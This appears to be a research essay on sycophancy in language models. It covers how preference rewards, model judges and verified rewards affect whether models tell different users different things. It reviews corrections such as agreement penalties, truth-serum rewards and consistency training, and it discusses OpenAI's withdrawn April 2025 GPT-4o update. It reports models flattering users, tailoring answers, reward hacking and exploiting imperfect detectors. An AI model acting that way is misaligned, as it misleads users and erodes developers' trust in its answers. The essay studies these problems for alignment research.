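The same method could test tailoring directly. Researchers could ask a model for the probability that sugar causes hyperactivity, once with the father's opinion in the prompt and once with the teacher's. Then, in separate conversations, they could have it plan a school menu for each of them. If the probabilities differed but the menus treated sugar the same way, the model would probably be misstating its view to at least one of them. If the menus differed too, the user's opinion would have affected more than the model's statements.

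## Does correcting the reward make answers more consistent?

If a reward for agreement causes a model to tell different users different things, removing that reward should make its answers more consistent. Few corrections isolate the reward's effect, because researchers usually train a finished model further. If that works, it shows that the behaviour can be reduced, but not what caused it. A better test changes only the reward and keeps the rest of the training the same.

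### A penalty for agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues derive a correction of this cleaner kind from their theorems on amplification. They start with a constraint. When a user states a false belief, the trained model may not agree more often than the starting model did:

P(trained model agrees) ≤ P(starting model agrees)

Many models would satisfy this condition, including the starting model. Shapira and colleagues choose the one closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced, so that the correction preserves as much as possible of what the model learned in training.

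They prove that this closest model scales down the probability of every agreeing reply by the same factor. A clear agreeing reply therefore stays more likely than a muddled one. Because training multiplies each probability by e^(βr), the scaling amounts to subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing reply:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λg

As before, g is 1 for an agreeing reply and 0 for any other. To find λ, let p be the starting probability of agreement, and let m₁ and m₀ again be the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and other replies. Ordinary training gives the two groups total weights of pm₁ and (1 − p)m₀. Agreement stays at p if the penalty makes the two averages equal, so m₁e^(−βλ) = m₀ and

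λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training doesn't increase agreement and the penalty is zero. In the earlier example, β = 1 and m₁/m₀ = 2.72, and ordinary training raised agreement with the father from 20% to 40%. The penalty in that case is 1, and with this penalty agreement stays at 20%.

The correction prevents preference training from making the model agree with users more, but it doesn't reduce the agreement already present in the starting model. Even if the correction worked perfectly and were extended from false beliefs to opinions, Tülu 3 would still side with users on 84.8% of opinion questions, as it did before preference training.

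The penalty also applies only to false beliefs, so it changes the father's conversation but not the teacher's. The table uses the earlier two-user formulas for a model that starts undecided, with a reward a for agreement (βa = 1) and a reward c for the true answer.

| Reward for truth | Correction | "No" to the teacher | "No" to the father | Two-user gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| βc = 0 | None | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
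| βc = 0 | Penalty on false beliefs | 73% | 50% | 0.23 |
| βc = 2 | None, or penalty on false beliefs | 95% | 73% | 0.22 |
| βc = 2 | Penalty on all agreement, βλ = 1 | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| βc = 2 | Penalty on all agreement, βλ = 3 | 50% | 98% | −0.48 |

In the third row, training already makes the model less likely to endorse the father's mistake, so the constraint holds and the penalty is zero. The 22-point gap remains. To close it, a developer would have to penalise agreement with the teacher too, even though she is right.

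The penalty also requires a detector that can identify the user's view and tell whether a reply endorses it. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a small classifier, a probe or a language model as judge. They warn that people often imply their views without stating them, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. They didn't train a model with their correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a signal of agreement from the reward.

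*From Constitutions to Control* comes closer to testing coherence itself. The paper uses a reward that is a weighted sum of named features and varies only the weight on sycophancy. With a larger penalty, the model's ratings of the same content differed substantially less between users who said they liked it and users who said they disliked it. This is good evidence that the reward can make a model tailor its answers to the user. Some difference remained, partly because the grading was imprecise. If the grader gives the more sycophantic of two replies the lower sycophancy score, a strong penalty can still favour that reply.

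### When the correction removes too much

In the last row of the table, the penalty is too large. The model tends to disagree with whatever each user believes, and the teacher gets the right answer only half the time. With only false beliefs in the test, this penalty would look successful, because the father is told "no" in 98% of replies.

Fein and colleagues encountered a similar difficulty with real reward models. They took questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggestion from the user. A reward model that ignored the suggestion would still score the correct answer highest.

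| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer | Smallest possible two-user gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% | 0.20 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% | 0.58 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 31% | 89% | 0.20 |

The last column follows from the other two. For example, AllenAI-Llama favours the wrong answer 58% of the time when the user suggests it and at most 0.4% of the time when the user suggests the right answer, so the gap is about 0.58.

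The researchers then looked for a direction in the reward models' activations that corresponded to agreement, and removed it:

new activations = h − (p · h)p

where h is the original list of activations and p is the direction, scaled to length 1. The same method worked well against other biases. It greatly reduced the penalty for hedged answers, for example, with almost no loss of accuracy on a general test of reward models. For agreement it failed. Fein and colleagues could not reduce support for users' wrong answers without also reducing support for their right ones or accepting some other cost.

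The correction involves a trade-off, rather than making the reward model disagree with everything. This is still a serious problem, because these reward models could already identify the right answers. Removing only the user's influence would have moved support for those answers towards 100%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement overlaps with useful signals in the activations. They tried only linear corrections, so a more complex one might still separate the two. They also did not train a language model on the results.

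### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Another approach uses a reward that neither raters nor an answer key can influence. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the economist Dražen Prelec devised to encourage honest answers in surveys. This method rewards an answer that is more common than the respondents predicted.

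The respondents here are 64 replies from one model to the same message, which contains a true/false question and the user's opinion. Each reply gives an answer and a prediction of how often others will say "true". Its reward has two parts:

information score = ln(share giving this answer / average predicted share)

prediction score = −KL(actual shares ‖ this reply's prediction)

The first part of the score uses the geometric mean of the predictions. Suppose 70% of the replies to the father call the sugar claim false, while the predictions average 60% for "false" and 40% for "true". A reply of "false" scores ln(0.70/0.60), or 0.15, and a reply of "true" scores ln(0.30/0.40), or −0.29. The prediction score is highest, at zero, when a reply predicts the shares exactly.

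If some replies repeat the father's opinion, accurate predictions already account for them, so "true" is not more common than predicted. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, repeating the user's view then earns less on average than answering honestly. The proof treats each reply as a rational agent with private evidence. It only compares expected rewards, so it doesn't guarantee that training will reduce sycophancy. The prompt also asked the model to predict people's answers, which are only a proxy for the answers in its other replies.

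On 100 test questions, adding the user's opinion changed SmolLM3's answer 23% of the time before this training and 4% after it. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without it fell by two percentage points, which was not a significant change. The other four models, all with 3 to 4 billion parameters, responded less well to the training.

| Model | Change in answers altered by the user's opinion (points) | Same, when the prompt also asked for a prediction |
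|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −19.0 | −18.5 |
| Phi-3 mini | −9.2 | −12.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.7 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | +2.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.0 | −1.0 |

Only SmolLM3's two changes and Phi-3's second were statistically significant. When Phi-3's training was left to run, the model collapsed onto one answer, which it gave with or without the user's opinion, so the researchers used the answer key to pick an earlier checkpoint by hand. SmolLM3 collapsed in the same way when they used the information score alone. A model that collapsed like this would score well on a measure of coherence alone.

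In a separate test with five rounds of pressure, all five models held their positions for longer on average, three of them significantly so.

It is also unclear whether the intended mechanism reduced the user's influence. When Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded SmolLM3 only for its predictions, which puts no direct pressure on the answer, the influence still fell by 14 to 21 points. They say their analysis cannot explain this. A plain reward for correct answers worked about as well as the full score, reducing the influence by 18 to 22 points. This result matters to the case for verified reward because the RLVR stages of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 barely reduced yielding. One difference is that every training prompt here contained a user's opinion.

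The method's main drawback was the amount of computation it needed. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples that paired users' opinions with correct answers used about an eightieth as much, and the resulting model changed only 1% of its answers. The researchers trained each version only once, so differences of a few points may be noise.

### Rewarding steps that reduce uncertainty

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, rewarded a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Their method, SMART, first searches through many possible lines of reasoning, trying more branches where the model is unsure what to write next. It then trains the model on the results with two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for each step that reduces uncertainty:

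progress reward = H(answer before the step) − H(answer after the step)

H is entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. A step that moves the model from 50% to 90% sure of "no" gets a reward of 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. A step that makes it 90% sure of "yes" gets the same reward, so the reward for the final answer has to determine which answer the model moves toward.

The table shows each model's accuracy after a user objected to its answer, and how often it accepted a tentative but correct suggestion. The suggestions covered 1,000 questions that the model had first answered wrongly.

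| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no objection | 55.6% | 51.9% | 57.8% |
| After an objection, untrained | 12.4% | 18.3% | 13.2% |
| After an objection, outcome reward only | 36.6% | 30.8% | 45.2% |
| After an objection, SMART | 51.6% | 50.2% | 59.6% |
| Accepts a right suggestion, fine-tuned to disagree | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| Accepts a right suggestion, outcome reward only | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
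| Accepts a right suggestion, SMART | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

SMART almost removed the damage done by objections. When the user put wrong information in the question, it also raised accuracy from 7–12% to 43–50%. The Llama 2 result is uncertain because the reported gain is ten points smaller than the difference between the reported accuracies. The models' general abilities declined slightly.

Beigi and colleagues read the low acceptance rates of the other methods as over-correction: the models had learned to distrust users even when the users were right. That is plausible for the models fine-tuned on examples of disagreement. But a user who says "I think the answer is X, I am not sure" gives no evidence beyond their opinion, so a high acceptance rate can also be deference that happens to improve accuracy. Models that were asked to reason step by step, without extra training, had acceptance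 rates of 61% to 75% but almost never resisted wrong suggestions. To separate good judgment from deference, a test would have to try both right and wrong suggestions on the same questions.

The improvement also depended on the wording of the user's objection. When it changed from "I don't think that's right, are you sure" to "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect", Llama 2's accuracy after SMART dropped from 51.6% to 38.9%.

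### Training for the same answer

The methods so far change what a single reply earns and hope that coherence follows. Irpan and colleagues trained for coherence directly. A model first answers a neutral question. It then learns to give that same answer when the user adds an opinion, by minimising

loss = −ln P(neutral answer | question with the user's opinion)

On the sugar question, the father and the teacher would both get the answer the model gives when nobody states a view. If this worked perfectly, the difference in log-odds between the two users would be zero, however unsure the model was. The method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so it could in principle cover moral disputes.

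In a second version, the researchers trained the model to match its activations on the question with the opinion to those on the neutral question. They also tried DPO, with the model's answer to the neutral question as the preferred reply and its answer to the question with the opinion as the rejected one. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested.

| Model | Before | Same answer | Same activations | DPO | If the user had no influence |
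|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 62% | 64% | 72% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 80% | 82% | 72% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 74% | 73% | 66% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% | 73% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 89% | 87% | 73% | 97% |

The last column is an estimate. A model that gets 39% of neutral questions wrong would choose the suggested answer about 13% of the time even if no one suggested it, assuming its mistakes fall evenly on three wrong options. Against that baseline, training the model to give the same answer removed between 30% and 45% of the user's influence. Accuracy on neutral questions changed by less than two points in every model.

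An experiment without training supports the estimate for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. Irpan and colleagues replaced the model's activations on the opinionated question with those from the neutral one, and it then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time. Training restored much less of the neutral behaviour than this replacement did.

The suggested answers were always wrong, in both training and testing, so the results can't rule out that a model improved by learning to avoid whatever option the user named. The method also extends the answer a model gives neutral users to other conversations, whether or not that answer is good. A model that tells neutral users that sugar causes hyperactivity would learn to tell the teacher the same thing. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work in which such training made existing misbehaviour worse.

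### Can pairwise preferences be repaired?

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Quan Cheng (2026; not the lead author of *ELEPHANT*) argues that no amount of preference data can remove a model's tendency to agree with users. When people choose the better of two replies, they weigh accuracy, tone, detail and much else, and the right balance depends on who is asking. Their choice records only which reply they preferred, not why. Better replies also tend to agree with the user, so a model learns agreement as a shortcut. Cheng recommends asking people what is wrong with a reply instead, because he thinks that errors are discrete and that people can check them independently.

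If raters favour agreement, collecting more of their choices will only measure that bias more precisely, as Shapira and colleagues' theorem on unlimited data implies. Cleaning the data may not help either. Blank and colleagues removed 60,000 suspect pairs from Olmo 3's data, but this did not make the model give in to users less.

But the stronger claim, that the pairwise form is at fault, doesn't fit the experiments. A Bradley-Terry reward can give "no" the same score for the father and the teacher if the pairs favour "no" in both conversations. Training on Irpan and colleagues' DPO pairs, which favoured the untailored answer, reduced deference in four of five models. Training on Tülu 3's official preference data also reduced capitulation. Reward models can also learn to discount some flattery. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports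 a test with a sycophantic phrase added to part of a preference dataset. A standard Bradley-Terry model was generally less accurate than the alternatives trained on the same pairs. This is a modest success, because a fixed phrase is much easier to discount than the agreement that Fein and colleagues failed to isolate.

DPO made Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic, even though every pair favoured the answer it gave without the user's opinion. This may be because Gemini already resisted most suggestions, so the two replies in many pairs would have given the same answer and differed only in style. DPO would then have trained it on those differences in style, much as Olmo 3 seems to have learned to capitulate from pairs that contained almost no objections. Pairwise training can reduce tailoring, but a developer can't tell from the labels alone whether it will.

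Cheng's alternative has a limit, which he partly concedes by leaving helpfulness and tone to preferences. A rule against false statements pushes the father's and the teacher's answers towards the same facts. But in the dispute between the mother and daughter, the wrong verdict can't be identified by such a rule, and a model could tell both that they weren't at fault without stating anything a checker would mark as false.

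## Which pressure is stronger in current training mixes?

In Olmo 3, the open model with the most detailed public record of its training, the final reinforcement-learning stage used about 17 times as much computing power as preference training. Most prompts in that stage had answers or instructions that a program could check. But when a user asks for advice or states a political opinion, the rewards usually come from preferences or another model's judgment. Program-checked rewards therefore probably have more influence than these other rewards on how a model answers questions with checkable answers, but less on how it responds to requests for advice and political opinions.

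### What "stronger" could mean

"Stronger" could mean that a reward takes up more of the training compute or data, that it changes behaviour more during a stage, or that it decides which answer the released model gives. These measures can give different answers, as they do for Olmo 3 7B Instruct. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours for each training stage, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. The table compares these hours with the changes in behaviour that Yang and colleagues, Blank and colleagues, and Ettinger and colleagues measured.

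| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Preference training (DPO) | Final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 225 | 3,777 |
| Agreement with users' opinions (points) | +2.2 | +11.7 |
| Correct answers dropped after an objection that names no alternative (points) | +19.1 | +1.4 |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems (points) | +14.5 | +7.7 |
| Score on AlpacaEval, in which a model judges replies to general requests (points) | +21.5 | −2.4 |

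Reinforcement learning used far more compute than DPO and had a larger effect on the model's opinions. It moved them towards those of its users, but a reward for checked outcomes should do the opposite. DPO did more to make the model drop correct answers. It also improved the mathematics score more, though we might have expected verified reward to do that.

Reinforcement learning also changed the model less than its GPU-hours suggest. About 88% of those hours went to generating replies for scoring. The other 472 went to updating the model, but Morrison and colleagues report that the processors doing the updating were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for replies. If that also held for this model, active updating took about 118 hours, roughly half of DPO's total.

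Ranking the stages by number of examples gives yet another order. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused part of Olmo 3's recipe, gives the composition of both the SFT and DPO datasets, listing 2.1 million examples for SFT and 150,000 pairs for DPO. Blank and colleagues counted about 260,000 pairs. The final stage drew on about 172,000 prompts. By this count, SFT is by far the largest stage, and it doesn't use either kind of reward directly.

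To find out which reward determines an answer, we have to compare the rewards that apply to the same question. Suppose a developer trains a model on 900 mathematics problems with answer keys and 100 requests for advice, scored by a judge that slightly favors answers that agree with the user. Nine tenths of the prompts have verified rewards, and the largest measured improvement may well be in mathematics. But the mathematics rewards don't apply to the dispute between the mother and daughter, so the gap between the model's answers to the two users would be just as large if the developer had left out the mathematics problems.

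That assumes nothing the model learns from mathematics affects its advice. Some of it probably does, but adding more problems that don't include a user's opinion mostly dilutes the reward for agreement instead of opposing it.

### What the published recipes contain

The open recipes differ mainly in how much reinforcement learning they include and what it rewards. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the Tülu 3 recipe, which the Allen Institute also used for Olmo 2. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

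| Recipe | Stages after pretraining | Rewards from a program's check | Rewards from preferences or a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Includes mathematics, but not code | Preference pairs |
| SmolLM3 | Mid-training, SFT, preference training | No RLVR stage | Preference pairs |
| Olmo 3 Instruct and Think | Mid-training, SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code, precise instructions | Preference pairs, general chat |
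| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | Correct answers, correct format | None |

DeepSeek's researchers did not use a learned reward model to train R1-Zero because they found that one may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the developer intended. They also stopped trying to reward individual reasoning steps, partly because they found it hard to judge whether a step was correct and partly because a model used to judge the steps could be exploited.

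This suggests a practical reason why verified reward takes up so much compute. The longer a developer trains against a learned reward, the more the model can exploit the reward's errors, so it is better to stop early. A check against a known answer is harder to exploit, so training can run longer. In the earlier formulas, this means developers can use a larger β for verified reward than for preferences.

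Olmo 3's compute figures fit this account. Reinforcement learning took 57% of the GPU-hours spent on the 7B Instruct model after its base stage, while SFT took 39% and DPO 3%. Reinforcement learning took 84% of the post-base hours for the 32B reasoning model, which writes much longer replies. If pretraining is included, reinforcement learning accounts for only about 1.5% of the GPU-hours spent on the 7B Instruct model.

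However, the stages' names are a poor guide to the pressures within them. Ettinger and colleagues also used outcome checks during SFT, keeping only the example programs that passed tests and the replies that met every stated constraint. Their preference data covered much more than conversation. In the list that *Alignment Pretraining* reproduces, only about a fifth of the DPO pairs came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, while precise instructions, code and science supplied at least 60%. The final stage, which others often call RLVR, included prompts that no program could check.

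| Prompts in Olmo 3's final stage | How they are scored | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Program compares the answer with a known one | 37% | 29% |
| Code | Program runs tests | 12% | 22% |
| Precise instructions | Program checks each constraint | 22% | 29% |
| Chat with a reference answer | Model compares the reply with the reference | 18% | 14% |
| Chat without a reference answer | Model judges the quality of the reply | 11% | 7% |

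The split between the last two rows is an estimate. It assumes that the WildChat prompts had no reference answers and that the other chat prompts, which included university exam questions, had them.

On these figures, programs scored 71% of the Instruct model's prompts. That share overstates the pressure towards one answer for every user, because it includes prompts with precise instructions, where the model is rewarded for doing what the user asked. Only replies to the mathematics and code prompts, which make up 49% of the total, are all held to a standard that the user didn't set.

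*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each domain, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on domain-specific prompts and rewards. For V4, the company replaced the reinforcement learning stage that had covered several domains together in its previous model with on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes its own replies and learns to match how the specialist models would have continued them.

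Under this method, the student inherits whatever each specialist learned, and the final stage doesn't directly reward agreement or correctness. If a specialist in mathematics gives every user the same answer and a specialist in conversation tailors its advice to each user, the student could learn both habits. The share of verified reward across all the specialists would then be a poor guide to how consistent the student is in any one domain.

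### When another model is the judge

Model judges fall between human preferences and answer keys. No person approves the individual reply, but the score still depends on the taste of the people whose preferences shaped the judge, or of the developer who wrote its instructions.

A judge works more like an answer key when it is given a reference answer. In Olmo 3's final stage, the judge scored each chat reply between 0 and 1, and for some prompts it compared the reply with a reference answer. If the reference states that sugar doesn't make children hyperactive, it applies to both the father and the teacher, and the judge works much like a checker as long as a reply's warmth or confidence doesn't affect the score. Without a reference, the score depends on the judge's own standard for a good reply, and it may rate the reply that confirms the father's view as more helpful.

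A rubric narrows this freedom by dividing the judgment into written criteria. The reward is then a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × (score on criterion 1) + w₂ × (score on criterion 2) + …

For the sugar question, one criterion might be "reports what controlled trials found" and another "takes the user's concern seriously". The first favours the same answer in both conversations. A model could meet the second by politely correcting the user, but a lenient judge might also give full marks for agreeing. Careful wording helps but doesn't guarantee the result. For example, sycophancy still had a positive weight in Gemma's choices under Anthropic's constitution.

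Evidence on whether model judges increase deference is mixed. When Blank and colleagues trained Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint only on the DPO pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, capitulation rose by less than half as much as with the full dataset. Tülu 3's official pairs, which also came from a GPT judge, reduced capitulation. The outcome seems to depend on the judge and on the replies it has to choose from.

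Training on chat replies scored by a judge model may help explain why Olmo 3 Instruct agreed with users' opinions so much more after its final stage. About 50,000 of that stage's prompts were general chat, and the conversations in WildChat include political debates. The default judge was Qwen3-32B with its reasoning turned off, which had also written the preferred replies for much of DPO. Qwen3-32B itself abandons some correct answers under pressure, but that doesn't prove that it rewards agreement in other models' replies.

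A comparison with Tülu 3 supports the same conclusion. Ettinger and colleagues describe general chat as an addition to the earlier recipe, and Tülu 3's agreement with users rose much less during RLVR. But this compares only two models, which also differ in their base models, SFT data and DPO data.

A direct test would be to repeat Olmo 3's final stage without the chat prompts and check whether agreement still rises. The data and code are public. The 7B run would cost about $7,500 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use in their estimates.

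### Why a prompt's reward matters more than its share

The share of prompts with each kind of reward doesn't show how hard each one pushes. Like the method that Bottman and Oblomkov analysed, Olmo 3's reinforcement learning compares each reply with others to the same prompt:

advantage = reward of this reply − average reward of the group

If a model solves a mathematics problem half the time, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If half its replies to a chat prompt agree with the user and score 0.8, while the other half correct the user and score 0.7, their advantages are +0.05 and −0.05. The answers to the mathematics problem therefore get ten times as much weight in the model's training update.

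Many developers also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this example, that would make the advantages +1 and −1 for both prompts, so the judge's slight preference for agreement would affect training as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Ettinger and colleagues left out the division for other reasons. This choice can change the balance between the two rewards tenfold, even with the same prompts and the same amount of compute.

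Two other choices in Olmo 3 could strengthen the influence of the judged reward as training goes on. Ettinger and colleagues discarded any group of replies that all earned the same reward, and they scored chat replies on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the model reliably solves a mathematics problem, that problem stops contributing to training. Chat scores are less likely to be identical, so chat prompts can keep contributing for longer.

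They also removed the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which holds a model close to its starting point, and they describe removing it as common practice. Without the penalty, even a small advantage for agreement can accumulate over a long run unless another part of the reward opposes it. Runs are also getting longer. The team extended the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's run from 750 to 2,300 steps and stopped only because it ran out of compute. The longer run included chat prompts as well as mathematics.

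One result from Ettinger and colleagues suggests that prompts scored by a judge can determine how a model behaves in conversation, even when they are a minority of the training mix. When they trained a model only on precise instructions, it got better at following instructions, but its AlpacaEval score fell. When they used the full mixture, in which a judge scored the replies to chat prompts that made up about a fifth of the total, the model followed instructions about as well and kept its high AlpacaEval score. They attribute the high score to the judge's reward. AlpacaEval measures the general quality of replies, so this result doesn't show that the reward also determined whether the model agreed with users.

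### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of preferences prevailing in a commercial model is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had begun to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions.

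OpenAI trained its models on several reward signals at once, which measured whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

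An invented example shows how a new signal can reverse the direction of training while it is still the smaller part of the reward. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.5 off a reply that agrees with the user, the thumbs-up signal adds 1, and w is the weight on the thumbs-up signal:

total reward for agreement = (1 − w) × (−0.5) + w × 1

| Weight on thumbs-up signal | Total reward for agreement |
|---|---|
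| 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | +0.1 |

Training starts to favour agreement when w passes one third. At a weight of 0.4, it does so even though the primary signal still makes up most of the reward. The example also shows how changes that each look harmless alone could cause trouble together. OpenAI thinks something like this happened, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

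The thumbs-up signal fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that rewards become more sycophantic when people rate replies to their own messages. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes a comment by Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who called it risky to include such data at all. OpenAI said in its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

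OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. None of its automatic evaluations measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

Trials with users are especially poor at detecting tailoring. In a trial like OpenAI's, some users get the new model and others keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups' ratings and behaviour. If the new model agrees with both the father and the teacher, both may rate it highly, because neither sees the other's conversation. Adding participants would make the high rating more certain but would not reveal the tailoring.

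After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, and let volunteers try some models earlier. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which might reduce the reward for flattery that people come to regret. But this measure still relies on users' opinions of their own conversations, and a father who never learns that he was wrong about sugar could remain satisfied for years.

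The episode is strong evidence that user feedback can push a commercial model towards agreement, although it comes from the company's own analysis. OpenAI tested the changes in combination and doesn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. Neither account includes data on whether users with opposite views got opposite answers. OpenAI's description of the reward signals also omits their weights. Yang and colleagues describe the detailed training recipes of leading commercial models as inaccessible, so outsiders can't calculate the balance of pressures for those models as they can for Olmo 3.

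### The answer for different kinds of question

For mathematics, code and puzzles, verified reward is probably the stronger pressure. A correct answer earns the full reward whatever the user believes, and developers can train on that reward for a long time. Models that reason before answering have also resisted users' wrong solutions well. We can be moderately confident in this conclusion when models get time to reason, but much less confident when they answer immediately, since the RLVR stages of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 did little to stop either model from abandoning correct answers.

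Facts that come up in conversation are harder to classify, because the form of the question can decide which reward applies. The sugar claim would have a reference answer if it were an exam question. If the father's message were in a collection of ordinary chats, a judge might score the reply only for its general quality. The model's firmness from pretraining may then do more than either reward to keep its answers consistent. Studies find small differences between users on well-known facts, which would fit this explanation, but no study has separated the effect of pretraining from that of the rewards on such questions.

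On personal advice and moral disputes, preferences and model judges are the stronger pressure, largely because there is no answer key to grade against. We can be fairly confident of this, but much less confident that current preference rewards favour agreement, or by how much. A developer can instruct a judge to penalise flattery, and OpenAI's primary reward signal seems to have penalised it before the April update. GPT-5.1 may be an example of a better balance, since a memory profile did not significantly change its advice.

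Results on political and philosophical opinions are the clearest sign that verified reward is not the stronger pressure in small open models. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, which both had an RLVR stage, ended with two-user gaps of about 0.87 on the opinion test, compared with about 0.83 for SmolLM3, which had no such stage. Recent commercial models rarely adopted users' positions on disputed policies in the puzzle experiment, but we can't tell whether verified reward contributed to that without knowing their training recipes.
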